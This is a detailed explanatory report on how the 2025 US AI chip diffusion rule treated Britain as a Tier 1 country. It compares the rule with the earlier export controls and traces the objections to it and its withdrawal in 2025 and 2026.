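# Britain's Tier 1 status under the 2025 US AI diffusion rule and its rescission

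## How the United States controlled AI chips before 2025, and where Britain stood

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, the United States issued an export rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, titled it the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but it became known as the diffusion rule. BIS placed the United Kingdom in the most favoured group, commonly called Tier 1, with the United States and 17 other allies and partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, never enforced it, and repealed most of it on 19 November 2026.

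Britain makes no chips of this class. British companies, universities and public bodies that want to train or run large AI models mostly buy or rent American-designed chips, on terms the US government can set. The value of Tier 1 status to them depends on what they could already buy under the US controls in force before January 2025.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An AI chip is a processor built to do one kind of arithmetic, multiplying numbers and adding up the results, hundreds of trillions of times a second. Training an AI model consists mostly of that arithmetic. A computer repeatedly passes data through the model, measures how good the output is, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No single chip is fast enough to train a leading model, so developers wire many thousands together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued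 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that this need for large clusters makes chips useful to control, because a government that decides where the chips go has a say in who can build the most advanced models.

American firms design most of the best AI chips. Nvidia leads, and AMD and Google design others, but none of the three runs its own chip factory. A modern factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs many customers to cover that cost, so design and manufacturing have largely become separate businesses. The American designers send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that pulled ahead of its rivals at making the smallest and fastest circuits.

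A finished chip can therefore travel from Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf without touching American soil. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing machines count as essential equipment. Chip designers use American design software and Taiwanese factories run American machines, so an advanced chip nearly always meets at least one of these conditions.

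US authority over a foreign-made AI chip depended on where the chip was going as well as how it was made. Under the version of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), US authority covered a foreign-made chip only if it was bound for one of a list of countries, or for a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In those cases, a seller in Taiwan needed the same licence as a seller in California. BIS also told chip factories to treat it as a warning sign if a company based in one of those places ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

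### From statute to licence

The legal authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, explains how this authority is exercised. The Act authorises the President to regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of that regulation. Commerce, through BIS, writes the Export Administration Regulations, maintains the Commerce Control List of controlled items, issues licences and investigates violations.

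The list covers goods, software and technical know-how, and every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. An entry describes the item in technical terms and gives the reason for control. The exporter then checks the destination. For AI chips that means consulting the country groups, a set of overlapping lists:

- The A groups hold partners. A:1, for instance, consists of nearly all the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. A:5 and A:6 hold countries that get easier treatment under US export rules.
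- The D groups hold countries that worry US officials: D:1 over national security, D:4 over missile technology, and D:5 because the United States has an arms embargo on them. China is in D:5.

If an item needs a licence for its destination, the exporter applies, and officials judge the application against a published policy. Under a "presumption of approval", they grant the licence unless they find a problem. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it by default. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying, if the exporter meets stated conditions. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let sellers ship powerful gaming chips and some weaker data-centre chips even to China if they gave BIS 25 days' notice and BIS raised no objection. If no licence is required, the exporter can ship without applying. The regulations also cover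 re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, so a British company cannot freely sell its American chips on to a buyer in China.

BIS makes most of these rules without consulting the public first. A US agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final version. An interim final rule takes effect immediately or within weeks, and the agency collects comments afterwards. BIS defended the practice in 2023, arguing that Chinese buyers would have stockpiled if it had delayed its October 2022 controls by six months. It added that the 2018 Act allows it to impose controls without a proposal.

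The next administration can undo such a rule just as quickly, because it needs only another rule, not a vote in Congress. The rule that repealed the diffusion rule took effect on the day it was published, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Commerce had already stopped enforcing the diffusion rule by press release, while its text stayed in the code of regulations, according to GAO.

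### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a single number for computing power. Since 2023 it has used total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives both about the same score. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result, and if it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results. The figure excludes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed.

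Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, shows how it works. Its fastest version performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

An H100 therefore scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a. A chip reaches that threshold with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits.

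Buyers could get around a limit on single chips by linking many smaller ones, so BIS also set thresholds for performance density. This is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls into the top class if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, and BIS treats it like an H100. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5, and 3A090 does not cover it. A middle class, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips that fall between the top class and those outside the entry. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside the entry unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

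### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips specifically on 7 October 2022. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, or to certain companies on a US blacklist called the Entity List. BIS's main stated concern was that China could use the chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited mass surveillance. The same rule restricted the machines China might use to make such chips itself.

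Controls on chip shipments to China could be bypassed in two obvious ways. A trader could buy chips in a third country and send them on to China, or a Chinese company could use chips in its own data centre abroad. The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November, addressed both.

To prevent resale, BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every destination in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Applications for D:1 and D:4 countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer belonged to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. The licence mainly let officials check who was buying, and BIS did not intend to cut off these countries' supply of chips.

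BIS introduced the headquarters test to restrict the supply of AI chips to Chinese data centres abroad. An exporter needed a licence to send AI chips to any other country if it knew that they were for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China, which could otherwise train AI models on chips that it could not lawfully import at home. The requirement expressly applies in A:5 and A:6 countries, and it was the only part of the chip controls that could apply inside Britain. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that it dates from November 2023.

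For a top-class chip such as the H100, the position from then until January 2025 was this:

| Destination | Headquarters of buyer and ultimate parent | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau or another D:5 country | Anywhere | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | Outside Macau and D:5 | Yes, with a presumption of approval |
| Britain | Macau or a D:5 country | Yes |
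| Britain | Britain, the United States or another country outside D:5 | No |

### Why British buyers needed no licence

The last row follows from the wording of section 742.6(a)(6)(iii). As the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote it in 2023, the section required a licence to send 3A090 chips to destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Britain is in none of those D groups. The bureau's table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists it in A:1 through A:5, so it would have been exempt even if it had also been in one of the D groups.

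The headquarters test did not require licences for British companies with British parents or for the American cloud companies that run data centres in Britain, because it applied only to companies with owners in Macau and D:5 countries. A British subsidiary of a Chinese group did need a licence.

It also made no difference if a chip was made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips had the same geographical limits as the licence requirement, so it did not bring a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a British-owned buyer in Britain under US authority. The only other ground for control in the 3A090 entry was anti-terrorism, which applies to a handful of countries and not to Britain.

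British buyers were still subject to US export law. The Entity List and the bans on certain military uses applied to sales in Britain as they did elsewhere, and separate rules on encryption covered some computers. An American seller had to write the 3A090 code on the commercial invoice. But a British company or university needed no licence under the chip controls to buy H100s, and BIS set no limit on the quantity.

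BIS amended the controls three times in 2024 without changing that. In April it made corrections and clarifications. In October it opened its validated end user scheme to data centres, so that approved companies could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The scheme was for places where chips already needed a licence. In December BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory going to Macau and D:5 countries.

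Later statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security support this reading. In the diffusion rule, the bureau listed the requirement for a licence to send top-class chips to every destination under the heading "New Worldwide License Requirements", and it again called that requirement new in its guidance of May 2026. Until January 2025, then, a British-owned buyer in Britain needed no exemption because no licence requirement applied to it.

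## The rule of January 2025 and what Tier 1 gave Britain

The diffusion rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, including Britain, but conditionally exempted most sales to British buyers. Those sales had not needed a licence before, so Tier 1 status benefited Britain only if it offered something besides access to chips it could already buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. It took legal effect at once, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. Companies that were ready could use the new exceptions and approvals straight away, according to BIS's Q&A page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

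### What the rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had based its earlier controls on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the armed forces of China and a few other states. The diffusion rule extended its focus to large numbers of chips in the rest of the world. Leading developers were increasing the computing power used for their largest models several-fold each year, and officials expected the next generation of models to make cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons much easier. A cluster big enough to train such a model was therefore a security concern in any country. BIS held that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the buyer was an approved company in an allied country with good export controls.

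BIS also gave reasons for allowing chip exports. Foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss. American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and might need to store models near their foreign customers.

The rule was a compromise that would let the technology spread but control where its most powerful parts went and how fast. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and "closely allied countries". BIS also wanted the newest models and largest clusters to spread in stages, so that people could study each generation's risks and develop safeguards before it spread.

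BIS pursued these aims through a worldwide licence requirement rather than by adding more countries to the existing list, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. If every sale needed either a licence or an exception, officials could attach conditions to any sale and would have a better idea of where the chips were.

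### A worldwide requirement and three groups of countries

The new licence requirement covered the top class of chips, 3A090.a, and computers containing them. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so US controls now applied to an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a British-owned company in Manchester. The requirement also applied to transfers within a country, so a British university would have needed a licence or an exception to sell used H100s to another British university.

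The rule added no new restrictions on some chips. The middle class of chips, 3A090.b, still needed a licence only for the countries and companies that the 2023 controls covered. Powerful gaming chips could be exported without a licence to any buyer outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer's owner was based in one of those places.

For top-class chips, BIS then divided the world into three groups. China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing presumption of denial. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Every other country was in the middle group.

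The names Tier 1 and Tier 2 are informal. BIS headed its list of favoured places "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", after the exception that applied to them. Lawyers soon described the system in tiers. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), for example, called it a three-tiered licensing framework.

BIS said it chose countries whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. It said these countries also had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The rule does not assess any individual country against these criteria. BIS did not explain how Britain met them, or why only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. It also did not set out a procedure for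 countries to join the list or contest their removal.

### The limits on Tier 2

A buyer in a Tier 2 country could get advanced chips through a small-order exception, an ordinary licence or approval as a validated end user. BIS set a different TPP limit for each route. The last column of the table gives these limits as rounded numbers of H100s, at 15,824 TPP per chip.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
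|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Approved company, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
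| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The small-order exception, called Low Processing Performance, was meant for buyers with no prospect of training a leading model. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and get a signed statement that the buyer was within its annual limit. BIS counted all of a corporate group's purchases against a single limit for the ultimate parent company, so the group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. These orders did not count against the national quota.

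Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the country reached the quota, and would refuse applications after that. The quota of 790 million TPP was a total for the whole period, not for each year, but chips that broke or left the country no longer counted towards it. Applicants had to attach a purchase order to show that they were not reserving part of the quota for later. Licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. The US could raise a country's quota by up to 100% if its government gave suitable security assurances, but the list of such countries was empty when the rule came out.

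A company that wanted more could apply to become a national validated end user. Each approval covered one country and gave the company an allowance separate from the national quota, so several approved companies could each reach the limit in the same country. BIS set these caps to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

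A rough calculation shows what the smaller limits meant in practice. The rule treated a model as advanced enough to control if its training took 10^26 operations or more. If a developer gets 40% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, which is an assumption, the training run needs:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That would take nearly five years with the 1,700 H100s of a single year's small-order allowance, or about two months with the national quota of 50,000. A country under the quota could therefore have trained one model at the threshold if a single developer had been able to gather all the chips. But the quota also had to serve every other licensed buyer, and it would have held the country back as leading developers moved on to much larger runs.

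### The exception for buyers in Britain

Buyers in Britain could use License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had no limit on quantity. To sell H100s to a British company under it, a seller would have gone through these steps:

1. Check that the buyer was located in one of the 19 listed places, and that it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in one of them.
2. Tell the buyer the chips' classification code.
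3. Obtain a signed certification from the buyer, meaning the company that would own the chips. Each buyer had to certify only once.
4. Send the certification to BIS before the first shipment, if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.
5. State in writing, with every shipment, that the chips were travelling under the exception.

In the certification, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the 19 places without permission from BIS. It also promised not to use them in ways that US export law prohibits, such as for certain military purposes. Finally, it promised not to rent them out through cloud services to train a controlled model, broadly one trained with at least 10^26 operations, for a customer from outside the 19.

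These promises would have restricted what British owners could do with their chips. The rule put Switzerland in Tier 2, so a British company would have needed authorisation to resell H100s to a Swiss-owned buyer there, which it could previously do without a licence under the chip controls. A British cloud company could still have rented chips to a Swiss customer for running models or training smaller ones, but not for training frontier models.

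The headquarters test also changed. The new exception admitted only buyers with owners in the 19 listed places, whereas the 2023 test had excluded buyers with owners in a few countries. In 2024, a London data centre owned by a Swiss, Emirati or Brazilian group needed no licence for H100s. Under the diffusion rule, it could have bought up to 1,700 a year as small orders if the rest of its group bought none that way. It would have needed a licence or company approval for more.

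It is unclear how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have judged a licence application from a Swiss-owned company in Britain, or from a British company that wanted to install chips in Switzerland. One paragraph of the rule gave a presumption of approval if either the chips' destination or the buyer's headquarters was on the favoured list, but another applied the quota policy if either was off it. Both paragraphs covered these companies, because Britain was on the list and Switzerland was not. BIS repeated both policies in the explanatory part of the rule without saying which prevailed.

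### Approval to build data centres abroad

A Tier 1 company could also apply to be a universal validated end user. One approval would let it build data centres in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, without needing a licence for each chip shipment or using up the host country's quota. Only companies headquartered in the 19 listed places, or with an ultimate parent there, could apply.

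In return, BIS limited where they could put their chips. At least 75% of a company's AI computing power had to stay in the 19 places, and no more than 7% could be in any one country outside them. The percentages applied to the combined TPP of all the top-class chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. British companies did not have to keep a minimum share in Britain or the United States, so they could have kept the full 75% in another of the 19 places, such as Norway.

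The American limit mattered to Britain as well, since American cloud companies run data centres there. An American company with a million H100s and universal status could have put at most 70,000 of them in Switzerland or India, but up to 500,000 in Britain if it had none in other foreign countries. The rule made Britain more attractive to such companies than any Tier 2 country, but it was also the first US chip control to cap how much they could build abroad in total, including in Britain.

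Universal status came with many other conditions. BIS required approved companies to:

- run their data centres to a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the most demanding level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and have an accredited assessor certify this every year
- keep windows out of the core server areas, and have either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time
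- vet staff for past work with the governments, armed forces and intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries
- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies
- follow US rules on outbound investment as if they were American
- report all their top-class chips to BIS twice a year and open their records and facilities to its auditors
- give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre.

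Several of these conditions also applied to the company's parents and subsidiaries. A British group that sought universal status to build in Brazil would have had to follow US investment rules in its dealings with China worldwide. BIS said it would decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and it could revoke the status if a company broke the conditions.

### The control on model weights

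The rule also introduced the first US export control specifically on the weights of advanced AI models. BIS added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It used computing power as a stand-in for capability, reasoning that the two tend to rise together, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The control applied only to closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a weaker model than it could download. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever someone published a more capable open model.

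Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the 19 places. BIS defended this strictness by pointing out that weights, unlike chips, can be copied. The loss from a stolen shipment of chips is limited to that shipment, but someone who steals a set of weights can use the model indefinitely and pass it on to others.

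British companies could also use the Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a licence exception, to receive controlled model weights. They could store the weights in Britain, or in any other country except Macau and those under an arms embargo, if the facility met the rule's standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. American companies could place their own models in British data centres on the same terms. If a company did not qualify for the exception and applied for a licence to bring weights to Britain, BIS would presume approval, provided the company's headquarters was also in one of the 19 countries.

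Weights trained in Britain also came under US control. A new BIS foreign direct product rule extended US law to the weights of any closed model above the threshold if the developer had trained it on controlled chips. A British laboratory that trained such a model in Britain on its own H100s could have shared the weights with a British, French or American company under the exception. It would have needed a US licence to send them to a Swiss company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

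US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the 19 Tier 1 countries, so a British laboratory could have let an Indian researcher on its permanent staff work with controlled weights.

The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet through applications or programming interfaces, in Britain or anywhere else. A British hospital that sent queries to a model on American servers did not need the weights, so the rule would not have affected it.

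### Three examples

#### A university buys 5,000 H100s

A British university with no foreign parent would have qualified for the Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It would have signed one certification, and the seller would have added a notice to each shipment. The order has a combined TPP of 79.1 million, below the 253 million at which the seller would have had to send the certification to BIS, so the seller could have kept it on file. In 2024 the university could have bought the same chips without either document.

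The same order from a Swiss university is nearly three times the annual small-order limit, so the seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would probably have approved it as long as the national quota had room, but the order would have used 10% of Switzerland's three-year quota. If other buyers had already used up the quota, BIS would have refused the licence. The university could then have bought the chips in small orders spread over three calendar years. It too could have bought them freely in 2024.

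#### A British cloud company places 100,000 H100s

If the company had kept all its chips in Britain and other Tier 1 countries, it would have needed no special status, because the Artificial Intelligence Authorization would have covered the purchases. The certification would have gone to BIS because the chips total about 1.58 billion TPP.

With universal status, a British company with 100,000 chips could have placed up to 25,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 7,000 in any one, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. The other 75,000 could have gone anywhere in the 19 Tier 1 places. An American company of the same size would have had to keep 50,000 in the United States.

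National status might have suited this company better. BIS offered it, "with certain limitations", to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so British companies could apply. At the end of 2025, it would have allowed the company up to 100,000 H100s in a single Tier 2 country, compared with 7,000 under universal status. The 7% limit exceeded 100,000 chips only for companies that owned more than about 1.4 million. Universal status spared smaller companies from applying separately for each country but allowed them fewer chips in any one of them. Combining the two would have been difficult because the universal limits applied to all the chips a company owned.

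#### A British subsidiary of a Chinese company buys H100s

The subsidiary would have failed the headquarters test regardless of how long it had operated in Britain or what it planned to do with the chips. It could not have used the Artificial Intelligence Authorization or the small-order exception, or become a validated end user. It would have needed a licence for even a single H100, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. Its position would have been much the same under the 2023 controls.

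The subsidiary might still have rented H100s from a British cloud company. The certification stopped the cloud company from renting them out to train a controlled model for such a customer. Unless some other US restriction applied to the customer, the company could rent them out for smaller training runs or to run existing models.

### What was new for Britain

BIS wrote that the rule made "minimal changes" for the favoured countries. That is a fair description for ordinary British chip buyers, who therefore gained almost nothing from Tier 1 status. Any value the status had must have come from Britain's rank above other countries, from universal validated end user status or from access to model weights.

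The case that Tier 1 benefited Britain is weakest for model weights, because the exception only spared British companies most of a restriction that the same rule created. To receive weights, they would still have had to meet security standards that did not apply before. British developers would also have needed US permission to send their own most advanced models to customers in most of the world.

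Universal status would have made it simpler for a British company to build in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, because a single approval would have covered many countries. Such a company already needed licences for top-class chips, or approval under the data centre scheme of October 2024. But in countries such as Switzerland and Brazil, where the company had needed no licence in 2024, universal status restored only part of the freedom that the rule took away. The companies best placed to benefit had data centres on several continents and more than a million chips, and the largest of these are American.

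Britain's main benefit was probably its rank above Tier 2 countries. A developer that wanted a very large cluster outside the United States would have found it much easier to build in Britain than in a Tier 2 country, so Britain might have attracted investment that would otherwise have gone to Switzerland, India or the Gulf. But the rule gave Britain no advantage over the 17 other favoured places, which include Ireland, France and Norway, so a developer choosing among them would have decided on other grounds, such as the price of electricity. Nobody knows how much investment the ranking would have moved, because BIS never enforced the rule.

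The rule also imposed some burdens, though the paperwork was light for most buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the whole rule to generate about 800 extra submissions from companies around the world, and estimated that one involving a licence exception would take an hour and a half on average. That estimate excludes the work of meeting the security standards, which would have been far greater for a company that wanted universal status or controlled weights. The limits on resale, on cloud customers and on buyers in Britain with Tier 2 owners probably mattered more than the forms, because they restricted business that had been lawful without US permission.

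In absolute terms, then, the rule left Britain slightly worse off than in 2024. Britain's advantage was relative and came from the rule's limits on other countries. Withdrawing the whole rule would remove that advantage but would not itself reduce Britain's supply of chips.

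## January 2025 to May 2026: objections, withdrawal and an unenforced rule

Most of the opposition to the diffusion rule came from American companies that sell or use AI chips, and from the governments of countries that BIS had put in Tier 2. Britain had less to complain about, and its government said very little. The Trump administration sided with the critics in May 2025, but it announced the rule's withdrawal in a press release, and the text was still legally in force a year later.

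### Objections from American companies

Nvidia objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia earned more from sales abroad than at home, and it had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. Earlier controls already governed its sales to China, which accounted for 17% of its revenue, but the new caps threatened its business in most of the rest of the world.

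The complaint about secrecy was partly fair. BIS had again issued a rule without first publishing a proposal. Its usual reason, that buyers would stockpile if warned, was weaker in 2025 because BIS gave companies 120 days to comply, and during that time a buyer in a country such as Switzerland could still order as many chips as it liked.

Nvidia also objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. This was misleading, since sellers could still ship gaming chips to most of the world without a licence.

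Trade bodies concentrated on lost sales. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that the rule would cede strategic markets to foreign competitors. Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* (2025) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, also criticised the rule. In early 2025 the loss of markets was still a forecast. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, struggled to make enough for customers in China, so a Tier 2 buyer who reached a cap had few other suppliers. But the quotas were due to run until the end of 2027, and a government that expects rationing has a reason to help another supplier grow, so the objection would have become stronger the longer the caps lasted.

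Companies also told officials that the rule was too complex, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). The companies had a good case, because the rule contained two policies for judging the same licence application from a Swiss-owned company in Britain, and BIS had not said which one applied.

The law firm Steptoe noted that some AI companies supported the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged the administration in April 2025 to keep it but change the details. It wanted BIS to reduce the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could order without a licence, and to let countries with secure data centres obtain more through agreements with Washington. Anthropic had a commercial interest, because it buys chips and competes with foreign developers who want the same ones.

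The main argument for the caps was that they would make smuggling harder. The headquarters test of 2023 worked only if the seller knew who owned the buyer. A front company in a country without controls could hide its owner and order thousands of chips. The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips such a company could get even if nobody discovered who owned it. Nvidia ignored this when it claimed that the rule would do nothing for security. But honest buyers in Tier 2 countries would have faced the same limits.

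### Objections from governments

The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Virkkunen, responsible for technology, and Šefčovič, responsible for trade, had raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the Trump administration, which was due to take office a week later.

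BIS had put ten EU members in Tier 1 and left out the other 17. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February, lists the excluded countries as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, including Poland and Czechia. Members of the Parliament complained that the split would undermine the single market and the EU's common approach to AI.

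The single market is meant to let goods and companies move freely among EU members, and the rule would have interfered with both. A French company would have needed US authorisation to send its H100s to a Polish-owned company in Warsaw. A Polish-owned company in Berlin would have failed the headquarters test although Germany was in Tier 1. Chips delivered to one member state can reach another without a customs check, which gave BIS a reason for caution. That was a reason to put all EU members in Tier 1 or none of them, but BIS included only some.

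Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported European researchers' fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on public supercomputers. The national quota of about 50,000 H100s over three years was large compared with most public machines, so the quota alone would have left few projects short of chips. The headquarters test could have caused more trouble, because the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and owns many of these machines, is based in Luxembourg, a Tier 2 country. On a plain reading of the rule, it would not have qualified for the main exception even for a supercomputer in Finland or Spain.

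Poland asked the Biden administration why it was in Tier 2 and never got a clear answer, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. The decision surprised many people in Poland because the country is a NATO member with a large American military presence. Fortune (2025) also named Mexico, Switzerland and Israel among the close partners that faced limits. BIS could answer these governments only in general terms, because it had published no assessment of any country.

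### What Britain said

The British government does not seem to have taken a public position on the rule, either in January 2025 or when the US withdrew it. On the day the rule was announced, the government was launching its own AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented to the House of Commons that afternoon (Hansard, 2025). The plan called for a large increase in computing power in Britain, which would depend on American-designed chips.

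Britain had reasons to stay quiet. It had little to protest, and praising the rule would have irritated European neighbours in Tier 2 and the incoming Trump administration. Ministers may also have had private assurances from Washington, but there is no public evidence that they lobbied for Tier 1 status or tried to keep it.

Some British politicians worried about American control over chips more generally. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026 (Hansard, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah pointed out that the foreign direct product rule lets the US restrict access to advanced chips and AI software. She added that the US could cut British companies off from cloud services at once by putting them on the Entity List. The US had these powers before it created Tier 1 and kept them after it withdrew the diffusion rule. Tier 1 status would not have protected a British company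 from either power.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

By the spring, officials were considering a system without tiers. Reuters reported in late April that one option was a worldwide licensing system based on agreements between governments. The United States could then set terms for each country and use chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks. Steptoe described the same idea in May and noted the administration had promised guidance "much simpler" than the Biden rule.

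On 7 May, Axios reported that the administration would scrap the rule and was working on a new control scheme, perhaps through an executive order. Companies were due to comply eight days later. Some had presumably spent money preparing, and they did not know what would replace the rule.

BIS made the decision official on 13 May, two days before compliance was due. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule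 in the meantime.

None of these reasons was specifically about Britain, which lost its rank because Washington wanted better relations with other countries. The complaint about second-tier status concerned countries that BIS had ranked below Britain. "Downgrading" was accurate for Switzerland and Poland, whose companies had needed no licence in 2024, but Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had needed licences since 2023, though the national caps were new. BIS did not mention the 18 favoured allies or say whether they would keep any advantage.

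The complaints about innovation and paperwork applied only slightly to Britain, because ordinary British buyers would have signed a single certification. British developers of very large models, and Swiss- or Emirati-owned companies with data centres in Britain, benefited more from the withdrawal.

Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world". Britain could reasonably expect to be one of them. But he named no countries and gave no criteria, whereas the diffusion rule had listed Britain by name, with legal consequences.

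Brussels Report quoted a Commission spokesperson who welcomed the withdrawal and repeated the American phrase about second-tier status almost word for word. The withdrawal removed the limits that the rule would have placed on the 17 EU members excluded from Tier 1.

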